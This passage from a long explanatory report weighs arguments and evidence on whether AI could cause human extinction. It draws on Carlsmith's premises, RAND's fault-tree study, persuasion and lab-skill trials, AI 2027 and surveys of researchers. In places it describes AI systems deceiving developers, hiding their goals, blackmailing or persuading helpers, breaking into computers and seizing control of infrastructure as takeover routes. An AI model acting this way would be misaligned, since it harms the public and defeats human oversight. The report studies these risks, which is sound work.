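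Carlsmith's 5 per cent is close to the 6.25 per cent from Cappelen and colleagues only by coincidence. His figure covers one kind of catastrophe over about fifty years, while theirs covers a few thousand years and includes misuse by terrorists. Both figures also cover outcomes short of extinction. Carlsmith includes futures in which people live on without power, and Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

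### How the division changes the answer

Both calculations multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur, but people have to estimate different events in each. Someone who thinks each of Carlsmith's steps towards an AI takeover is unlikely may find it equally unlikely that governments would ban powerful AI and keep it banned for a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues chose their approach partly because it makes sceptics explain how humanity would survive instead of only criticising stories about its destruction.

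The number of steps also affects the final probability. If someone won't give any step more than 80 per cent, however good the evidence, six steps produce at most 26 per cent and twelve steps at most 7 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried to guard against it by restating his argument with fewer premises in an appendix and keeping his probabilities consistent. He points out that using too few premises can create the opposite problem by hiding how many things have to happen. He also notes that a catastrophe could occur by a route that skips one of his steps, so his figure is a lower bound on this kind of risk by 2070.

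Dividing the future into years can make the same danger look much worse. With a constant risk of one in a thousand per year, humanity would have only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 3,000 years, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. Cappelen and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that oversight would have to be almost perfect. It assumes that people never get much better at managing the danger, but they did get much better at managing the dangers of electricity.

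The most serious errors come from dependence between the steps. Imagine that AI is either easy or hard to make safe, and that the two are equally likely. If it is easy, each of the four escapes has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and if it is hard, each has a 90 per cent chance. Someone who doesn't know which is true would correctly say that each escape, considered alone, has a 50 per cent chance of failing. Multiplying those four numbers gives 6.25 per cent again, but the true probability of doom is halfway between the optimist's answer and the pessimist's:

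(0.0001 + 0.6561) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.33, or about 33 per cent.

The simple multiplication is wrong because one failure is evidence that AI is hard to make safe, which makes the other escapes more likely to fail too. If the first fails, the second has an 82 per cent chance of failing. Cappelen et al. and Carlsmith both define their probabilities to allow for this, so their formulas are correct. But people still have to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had happened, and Carlsmith warns that they may not adjust their estimates enough.

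Dependence can also lower the risk, since a frightening accident would make a ban more likely. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which safety technology prevents an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that people who favour a ban should be ready to use the accidents and near misses that occur anyway, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

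### Whether AI will become powerful enough

The most direct objection to the first premise is that progress may stop before AI becomes so powerful. Bareis and colleagues reviewed a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who criticises the idea that AI will improve itself ever faster. Engineers are finding it harder to make transistors smaller, and research is yielding less for the same effort. He says that extraordinary claims about growth need extraordinary evidence. Cappelen and colleagues cite other sceptics, who argue that making language models larger will not teach them to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on.

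By mid-2026, no such plateau had appeared in METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, though these estimates are weak evidence about work in a laboratory or a factory. Cappelen and colleagues also reply that the danger may not require superintelligence. Millions of systems with roughly human abilities could be enough if people had put them in charge of much of the economy and of weapons. This only partly answers Thorstad, because a system with human abilities would have less of an advantage over the people trying to stop it.

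They also reply that today's obstacles may delay powerful AI for decades but hardly for thousands of years. That works for the period they chose, but a delay of several decades would matter greatly to someone who wants to know whether AI will kill people now alive.

### Whether people will correct the systems in time

The second and third premises describe tendencies that people could notice and correct. Carlsmith thinks there could be a series of increasingly severe failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, that people manage to contain. Each could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. People have held back from technologies before, including human cloning, and nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors than they otherwise would have.

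But Carlsmith also explains how correction could fail. Capabilities might increase too fast for anyone to learn from mistakes, especially if AI does much of the research. Safer systems might be more expensive or less capable, so careful companies could lose to careless ones. A system with long-term goals might hide its faults for years. His example is climate change. The first calculation of the greenhouse effect dates from 1896, and scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions continued.

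Cappelen and colleagues add that an accident is likely to lead to a ban only if an AI system clearly caused it and no small adjustment would have prevented it. Otherwise people will blame human error and fix the particular fault. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, fixing the security mistakes was sensible, but doing so also made it easier to believe there was no deeper problem.

### What the argument leaves out

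Richards and colleagues object that AI depends on people for everything it runs on, including electricity, chips, cables and mined metals. A superintelligence would presumably want to keep humans alive because it would understand that it needs them, much as humans need plants for oxygen. That would change only if everything from mining to manufacturing ran without people. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene.

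This is one of the best objections to the idea of a sudden takeover, but it is weaker against the slower version. Kulveit and colleagues argue that businesses and governments will automate these things themselves, because each step is profitable. Before then, a system might also get people to do physical work for it. Carlsmith lists payment, persuasion and blackmail as possible means, and many people would work for an employer they had never met if they were paid. Both sides therefore agree that people will have chances to intervene, but disagree about whether they will take them.

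Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the 81 papers discussed the material and political conditions for powerful AI, such as access to chips, investment and regulation. The papers mostly presented AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. Many also compared machines with humans in games and benchmark tests, as though success there showed general ability. This criticism applies less to Carlsmith, who discusses the billions of dollars that chip factories cost and the laboratories and physical experiments that new technology needs. He says that getting and keeping power would be far from easy even for a very capable system.

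Bareis and colleagues also distrust the calculations, which they say seem more precise and objective than the evidence justifies. The examples above support them, since a small change in the assumptions can turn 6 per cent into 33. But the numbers, used carefully, help to locate a disagreement. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's estimates except the 40 per cent for the third premise, and changes that to 80 per cent, doubles the final answer and can see that the disagreement is about that premise.

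The review has limits, some of which its authors acknowledge. It covers articles in two academic databases, while much of the debate takes place in books, reports and blogs. It also examines arguments about AI, not how AI behaves. It can therefore show that a conclusion lacks support in those papers, but not that the conclusion is false.

Richards and colleagues also object that the argument resembles Pascal's wager. Pascal reasoned that even a tiny chance of hell should make people believe in God, because hell would be infinitely bad. Similarly, extinction would be so bad that any probability above zero can seem to outweigh every other problem. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on a tiny probability, but not of Carlsmith, who estimated 5 per cent. Most people would insure a house against a fire that likely. Critics of Carlsmith need to show that his estimate is much too high.

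### Can anyone prove the argument wrong?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the prediction that AI will kill everyone is not scientific in its present form. She told CNN in the Scripps News report that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could show them to be wrong, and that claims that aren't falsifiable resemble religious arguments.

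She is right about the bare claim that AI will one day kill everyone. Each year of survival is compatible with it, and if it came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. A condition makes such a claim even harder to test. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, said in the same report that superintelligence will arrive "unless we take deliberate steps to stop it". If people take those steps and it never arrives, that would fit both his view and the view that it was never coming.

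The premises are easier to test separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a set of narrower claims, including that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from use. Researchers can test for this ability, and models now regularly detect when they are being tested. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether his claims were right.

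Even then, the argument is hard to test. A system that misbehaves in a test supports it, but if the system behaves well, a believer can say that it is hiding its real goals, so the test seems unable to count against the argument. Believers can avoid this only by saying in advance what would change their minds. For example, they might agree to lower their estimate of the risk if researchers could examine the workings of several very capable models and found no sign of concealed plans.

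Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, calls it "handwaving" to claim, without explaining how, that a superintelligence would find a way to kill everyone. He told CNN that this may be fine in a casual conversation or a debate, but that laws and policies need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

Soares replies that the exact method does not matter, because a superintelligence would think of strategies and technologies that humans cannot imagine. Chess provides some support for this, since an amateur playing a strong chess program can confidently predict defeat but cannot predict the program's moves. Anyone who could predict them could play as well as the program.

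But people are confident about the chess program because it has beaten many opponents, and no superintelligence has a track record. The rules of chess also guarantee that checkmate is possible, whereas intelligence cannot make a physically impossible plan work. Soares therefore doesn't need to name the method, but he still needs to show that one is likely to exist.

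## Working out whether AI could cause extinction

People can study whether AI could cause extinction by taking the deadliest known methods and working out what an AI system would need to kill everyone with each, since nobody can observe a superintelligence. Safety engineers have reasoned this way for decades about accidents too rare to estimate from past cases, such as nuclear meltdowns and burst dams.

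Suppose a town lies below a dam. Saying "the dam could burst" is alarming, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. A careful analyst first defines the outcome, such as a flood from the dam killing somebody in the town within the next year. She names a mechanism, such as water pouring over the top and washing the dam away, and lists the conditions for it, which are extreme rain and gates that fail to release the water. Then she checks each condition against evidence, using rainfall records and the maintenance log for the gates. She states how uncertain she is, because fifty years of records are a poor guide to a storm that comes once in a thousand years. Finally, she says what would change her conclusion, such as a crack in the concrete.

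A thriller about the same dam would also have a flood and a cause for it. But it would probably leave out the maintenance log, and the writer would never have to say what evidence could prove the story wrong.

### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down to the things that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. There had been too few meltdowns to calculate a rate, so the engineers identified the smaller failures that could lead to one, estimated how likely each was, and combined the estimates.

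The smaller failures join at gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if everything below the gate happens. The event above an OR gate happens if any one of the things below it does. For the dam, the tree might look like this:

```
Water goes over the top of the dam
└─ AND
   ├─ extreme rain
   └─ the gates stay shut
      └─ OR
         ├─ the power fails
         ├─ the motor fails
         └─ nobody is there to open them
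```

Suppose extreme rain comes in one year out of a hundred. When it comes, there is a 2 per cent chance that the power is off, a 1 per cent chance that the motor is broken and a 1 per cent chance that nobody is there. If these three failures are independent, the chance that the gates stay shut is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99), or about 4 per cent. The AND gate multiplies this by the chance of extreme rain, giving 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500 per year.

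But storms bring down power lines. If the power fails in half of all extreme storms, the gates stay shut in about 51 per cent of them, and the yearly chance rises to about one in 200. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a tree that leaves it out can make a dangerous dam look safe.

People can prevent the event above an AND gate by preventing any one of the things below it, but to prevent the event above an OR gate they have to prevent all of them. They can therefore stop a particular method of causing extinction by removing one thing it needs, but to prove that AI could never cause extinction they would have to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of.

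### The RAND study

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer, a physical scientist, described the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. He says he found pandemics and nuclear war more worrying than AI, so it was good practice to choose a hypothesis that one convincing counterexample would refute.

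The researchers asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

The nuclear case raises two questions: whether AI could start a nuclear war and whether that war would kill everyone. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND considered three ways AI might start one. A government could give AI a part in its launch decisions, AI could deceive officials with false messages or sensor readings, or it could gain control of the weapons without permission. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that RAND concluded AI could not cause a launch "at present" because the command systems have strict safeguards. That could change if governments brought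 AI into the chain of decisions or if AI broke into the command systems.

RAND found that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

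RAND took pathogens more seriously, although killing almost everyone is very different from killing everyone. If a disease killed 99.99 per cent of about 8.2 billion people, one person in 10,000 would survive:

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 people.

Vermeer says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only about 4,000 survivors, the disease would have to spare just one person in two million.

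This arithmetic somewhat understates the danger if the survivors are scattered at random, since a town of 20,000 would have only two left. It also overstates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that the disease reaches everybody. Isolated communities would cut themselves off and survive with their skills and families intact. RAND's researchers thought that someone could probably design an attack that killed nearly everyone it reached, but that AI would then have to find and kill the isolated groups too to cause extinction. They could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and they did not rule it out.

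Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles, even if AI made it happen faster. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. RAND calculated that a quantity of these gases weighing less than the plastic people produce each year could make the planet uninhabitable. It called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear what AI would contribute. An AI system would have to organise chemical production on a vast scale and hide its purpose and its effects. The warming would be difficult to hide because thermometers all over the world would record it.

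So the hypothesis held in the nuclear case, remained undecided for pathogens and nearly failed for deliberate heating. RAND added that an attacker could combine methods, for example by following a pandemic with nuclear strikes on the survivors. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction might come long after the attack.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch more closely for pandemics and pay for research on AI safety. Those measures would help even if AI never threatened anyone. His case against a shutdown is a judgement about what people should give up to avoid an uncertain catastrophe, so somebody could accept all of RAND's findings and still disagree with it.

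### Four conditions below one AND gate

RAND concluded that none of these catastrophes could kill everyone by accident. An AI system would need four things:

```
AI causes human extinction
└─ AND
   ├─ it has the objective of causing extinction
   ├─ it controls key physical systems
   ├─ it can persuade people and stay hidden
   └─ it can keep running without people
```

If any of these conditions is missing, some people survive, though billions could still die. A system that met every condition except the last might destroy the society that supplied its electricity and then stop working, leaving a few million people alive.

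The objective is the easiest condition to meet, since a person can type it in. In April 2023 an anonymous user told an AI agent named ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It searched the web for information about powerful bombs, posted on Twitter and got no further. An AI system might also acquire such an objective without anyone intending it, as the argument about misaligned goals describes. People who make that argument would loosen RAND's first condition, because they think a system could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* retells the best-known example, Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system that turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Such a system would need far more control over the physical world than any of RAND's scenarios require.

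Control of physical systems is harder to judge. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI can get into computers without permission. In September, according to Gulf News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within months a swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet and do billions of dollars of damage. Some experts quoted in the article consider this far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. A takeover could cause power, water and transport to fail and people to die, but that would still be far from extinction.

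AI would need robots or human helpers to carry out laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps inexperienced people in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on practical biology tasks that were safe stand-ins for more dangerous work. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models, with some safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

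Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

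The trial suggests that in mid-2025 AI advice did not usually turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models and users have both improved. The trial also did not include trained scientists, who are better at spotting wrong answers. But it supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. In September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research that might have made a virus more harmful. Such research can also lead to vaccines, so the request does not prove that anyone was planning an attack, but it shows why the next trial should include experienced people.

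### Whether AI can persuade people to help

The evidence about persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 written conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with either an AI model or a human. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world debating champions, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

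AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. No individual human persuader clearly outperformed it. Hackenburg and colleagues then let debaters practise against the AI model that had beaten them, but practice closed only part of the gap.

The AI models' advantage came mostly from writing faster and at greater length. They wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters. The number of factual claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

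In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Giving a few pence to a respected charity is very different from helping to kill people. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

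But rather than persuade the whole public, an AI system might need only a few people, each doing a job that looked harmless. It could keep talking to them, and it would not have to tell them what they were helping with. The experiments make this part of RAND's third condition more plausible than it was in May 2025.

The condition also requires the AI to stay hidden, but the evidence suggests this would be difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues note that identity checks may keep a persuasive system from reaching the people it targets. In the incidents of summer 2026, agents deceived some people for a time, but they left long records and people stopped them within days or weeks. A scheme that required years of secret work in thousands of places would be much harder to conceal, though people could have missed schemes that were better hidden.

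AI is furthest from meeting the fourth condition, because it still depends on people for power, parts and repairs. RAND expected that a pandemic that killed enough people would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure AI depends on. To avoid this, a system would need robots that could do people's work, including repairing each other. Nate Soares thinks people may build such robots. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he warned that robots able to build power plants and more robots could silently take humanity past a point of no return. According to the same report, Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling the Optimus robot, let alone for having robots build one another. Those delays make such robots seem less likely in the next few years, but they are weak evidence about the next thirty.

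### If people lose control first

Critics of the RAND study object that it imagined an attack on a world people still controlled, where governments would fight back and survivors would hide. Conquerors rarely need to kill a whole population to defeat it. In May 1940, German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nearly nine million, surrendered within hours. Over the next few years, the occupiers murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, partly with the help of Dutch population registers. The murders would have been far harder without control of the country.

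The four conditions would change if an AI system had gained that kind of control. It would no longer need to hide. It could order people to build the factories and robots that would later replace them, and it could search for isolated communities over decades instead of weeks. The fault tree therefore needs an OR gate near the top, with a sudden attack on one side and a takeover followed by extinction on the other. RAND's findings about lethality mainly concern the sudden attack.

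This is a strong objection, but it does not by itself make extinction likely. The system would still have to win control, and so far agents have not kept control even of the computers they broke into. It would also need a reason to kill people who had already submitted, and most conquerors have had no such reason. The objection does mean that an estimate of extinction depends heavily on an estimate of permanent loss of control, which RAND's study did not try to provide.

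Soares raises the second objection, that a superintelligence would not be limited to methods people know and so "does not need to take our nukes", as he told CNN. In a fault tree, this adds a branch labelled "some method nobody has thought of" below an OR gate. RAND cannot rule out that branch by examining three others, and nobody can examine the branch itself, so any probability someone gives it comes from their view of superintelligence rather than from evidence about weapons.

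People who work with dangerous systems tend to stress the obstacles to AI causing extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told CNN that nuclear facilities are "air-gapped", meaning they are not connected to the public internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, got in on a USB drive that somebody plugged into a machine. The builders of nuclear facilities also work to much stricter standards than ordinary software companies.

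Stuxnet is evidence for both sides. It shows that hacking skill alone may not be enough, but also that one person with a USB drive can defeat an air gap, and an AI system might persuade or deceive someone into doing so. But the worm damaged equipment at an enrichment plant, which is much easier than launching a missile through several layers of human authorisation.

Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, made a similar argument about laboratories. He compared the work to building a Lego model without instructions, except that the temperature, order and surroundings of every step matter, and one error can ruin the result. If a good design were enough, he said, inventing drugs would be easy. He also said that information about chemical weapons is already on the internet, but the weapons remain rare because laws and police control the supplies. Aum Shinrikyo,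 a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists, tried for years to commit mass murder with biological and chemical weapons. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, a tiny fraction of the number it had hoped to kill.

Thomas Larsen answers that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so a much cleverer system could trick one of them into making something dangerous. Soares suggests that it might use an automated laboratory instead. Either would get around the lack of hands, but some experiments would still fail, because a system that has never done something has to find out what works. A superintelligence might need fewer attempts than people do. Chemists and biologists could partly work out how many fewer by measuring how well today's models predict the results of ordinary, harmless experiments.

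### What a story like *AI 2027* adds

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times. Critics say that nobody can test a warning of extinction that lacks details, and that a detailed one sounds like science fiction.

*AI 2027* (2025), which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with Larsen and three others, tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up AI research while racing a Chinese rival. It has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and its AI systems deceive their developers, wait until people have built them a large robot economy, and then kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and makes its systems safer, and people survive, though a small group ends up with enormous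 power.

*AI 2027* includes details that a fault tree leaves out, such as the order of events and why people might let them happen. RAND treats surviving without human support as a huge obstacle for AI. In the story, people remove that obstacle because robots are profitable and each government fears falling behind the other. A reader who finds this unconvincing can point to the month when they think a real government would have stopped. The story also gives dates, so people can check its early parts against what happened.

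Its weakness is that adding detail makes a story seem more probable while making it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 at a conference of professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability on average, even though the countries could also have suspended relations without an invasion. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

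Adding a detail to a story can never make the whole story more likely, because every detail has to come true. If a story has twenty independent details and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that all of them come true is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. A reader who finds every page believable should therefore still expect something else to happen. *AI 2027* set its main events in 2027, though several of its writers thought when it was published that they would probably come later.

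But showing that one story is improbable does little to rule out the general danger, because many different stories could end the same way. If there were a hundred mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, the total chance of catastrophe would be 10 per cent. Sceptics of *AI 2027* therefore have to say whether they doubt its particular events or all the routes to the same ending. Larsen has since written *AI 2040*. According to Scripps News, even his most optimistic scenario ends with machines taking over at some unspecified point, so the most important event in the story is also the least detailed.

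Novelty can distort people's judgement too. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, Broad and Metz quote James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, who says people tolerate familiar risks and "fear the new ones". People worry more about flying than driving, although driving is more dangerous. AI is new, hard to understand and outside most people's control, so he would expect it to frighten people. This explains some of the fear but doesn't show that it is excessive, because a new danger may also be a large one.

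Richards and colleagues went further in Noema, arguing that unknowns grow so fast the further ahead we look that planning around forecasts of the far future is impractical. This is a good reason to distrust a story that gives a month for each event, but a weaker objection to a list of conditions, which people can recheck every year without predicting when any will be met.

### Estimating risk without a record of failures

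Probabilistic risk assessment covers methods for working out how an accident could happen and estimating how likely and how severe it would be. These include fault trees, which work backward from an accident to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forward from an initial event to its possible outcomes. For example, an analyst might start an event tree with an AI agent getting out of its test environment, then add branches for whether an alarm sounds, whether anyone responds and whether the off switch works.

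The method works well for a power station because parts such as pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates and use them to calculate the chance of a rare accident. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that this is difficult with AI because nobody can divide a modern model into parts with known failure rates, and a capable system may fail in ways that nobody included in the analysis. They compare the task to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

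Assessors can estimate probabilities in broad bands, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000", instead of giving a single number. They work forwards from what the AI system can do and backwards from the harms they want to prevent. They write down the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, and software combines the results into a report card. Broad bands reflect the uncertainty better than a precise figure, and the written assumptions let other people find mistakes. But without a record of failures, two competent assessors could still choose bands that differ by a factor of 100.

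The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on how to improve risk modelling and found no agreement on the best method. They compare two proposals. One describes specific scenarios and estimates how likely and how severe each would be. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Such a network could handle linked events, like the storm that also cuts the power to the dam. It also lets people revise their estimates as evidence arrives, so a new test of persuasion would change the estimate for every scenario that involves persuasion. People still have to supply the initial probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues say it is hard to get well-calibrated ones from experts.

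The Reactor Safety Study, which estimated how often nuclear reactors would have serious accidents, is a useful warning for attempts to estimate the risk from AI. In 1978 a review panel concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers. Its list of possible failures proved more useful than its estimate of their frequency, and the same may be true of studies of AI risk.

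A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain began to require one from every offshore oil and gas installation after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. The operator has to show that the installation is safe, so the regulator does not have to prove that it is dangerous.

A developer could argue that its AI system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. The first argument gets weaker as capabilities grow. The second depends on safeguards working under pressure, and OpenAI's did not in July 2026. The third is the hardest to support, because models can often detect when people are testing them.

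All of these methods would benefit from better records of small failures. An analyst could put the UK AI Security Institute's count of test runs with unauthorised actions in one of the lower boxes of a fault tree, though only for that kind of test. Airlines and pilots report near misses to the authorities, which gives safety analysts far more cases to study than crashes alone would. Outsiders still learn about most AI near misses only when a company decides to publish them.

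## What researchers, forecasters and the public estimate

There is no record of failures from which to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so estimates come from asking people. Since 2016, several organisations have asked AI researchers, skilled forecasters and ordinary adults. The typical researcher or forecaster gives a figure between a fraction of 1 per cent and 10 per cent, but a few people give one close to 100 per cent.

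### What a probability can mean here

A probability of human extinction is a degree of belief, a number for how strongly somebody expects it. The probability of a house fire can instead be a frequency, which an insurer gets by dividing the number of fires by the number of houses. Imagining a bet makes a degree of belief more definite. A person who thinks an event is 10 per cent likely should pay up to £10 for a ticket that is worth £100 if it happens. With extinction, nobody would be left to collect, so there is no penalty for a careless answer.

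Probability estimates can be checked in bulk. If a weather forecaster announces a 10 per cent chance of rain on a thousand days, it should rain on about a hundred of them. Superforecasters have done unusually well on this kind of test, mostly with questions about politics and economics that were settled within a year or so. That record is weak evidence of how well they can judge a unique event decades away. Telling whether 0.4 per cent or 3 per cent was nearer the truth would require at least a hundred comparable cases, and humanity is the only one.

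People in the AI industry call their personal estimate of the probability of doom p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. At a protest in Brussels, Didier Coeurnelle of the campaign group PauseAI likewise said people would not board a plane with a one in ten chance of exploding.

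The comparison is fair for anyone who sincerely believes the 10 per cent figure, because a 10 per cent chance of a crash is a reason to stay off the plane, whatever the estimate is based on. But p(doom) is less stable than a crash rate based on millions of flights, which one more safe landing barely changes. Someone could reasonably change their p(doom) from 10 per cent to 2 or 30 after hearing a single good argument.

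### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project in California led by Katja Grace, which questions people who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. For the 2023 round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent.

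About 68 per cent of these researchers thought that AI better than humans at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Yet 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones.

AI Impacts carried out the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10 per cent replied. The median answer to the same question had risen to 10 per cent, and the average was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance,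 and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

The median doubled in about a year, but the mean had already been around 16 per cent in 2023, so opinion moved less than the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a modest number of them change their answer. News reports also confuse the two measures. IFLScience, for example, called the 2023 median of 5 per cent the mean. The new figures also can't show how researchers reacted to the attack on Hugging Face, because the researchers answered a year and a half before it.

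### What a median can hide

A median can hide how much people disagree. If five people answer 0.1, 1, 5, 40 and 95 per cent, their median is 5 per cent, the same as if they had answered 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 per cent. The mean, however, is about 28 per cent for the first set of answers and 5 per cent for the second.

Researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of the answers were 1 per cent or lower and a quarter were 25 per cent or higher, with some as high as 100. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That overstates the disagreement a little, since three quarters of the respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or more, but someone who says 1 per cent and someone who says 100 expect very different futures.

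Close agreement would not prove much either if the estimates all came from the same source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10.0 per cent, and nine tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models were probably repeating published polls of experts, which were among the texts they had learned from. People read those polls too, so their estimates could agree for the same reason.

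### Who answers, and what exactly they answer

Most of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. Of those who answered, 51 per cent, or roughly 760 people, gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. The share among everyone invited would be about 4 per cent if none of those who did not answer would have said the same, and 96 per cent if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 51 per cent figure applies to everyone invited only if those who did not answer hold similar views to those who did.

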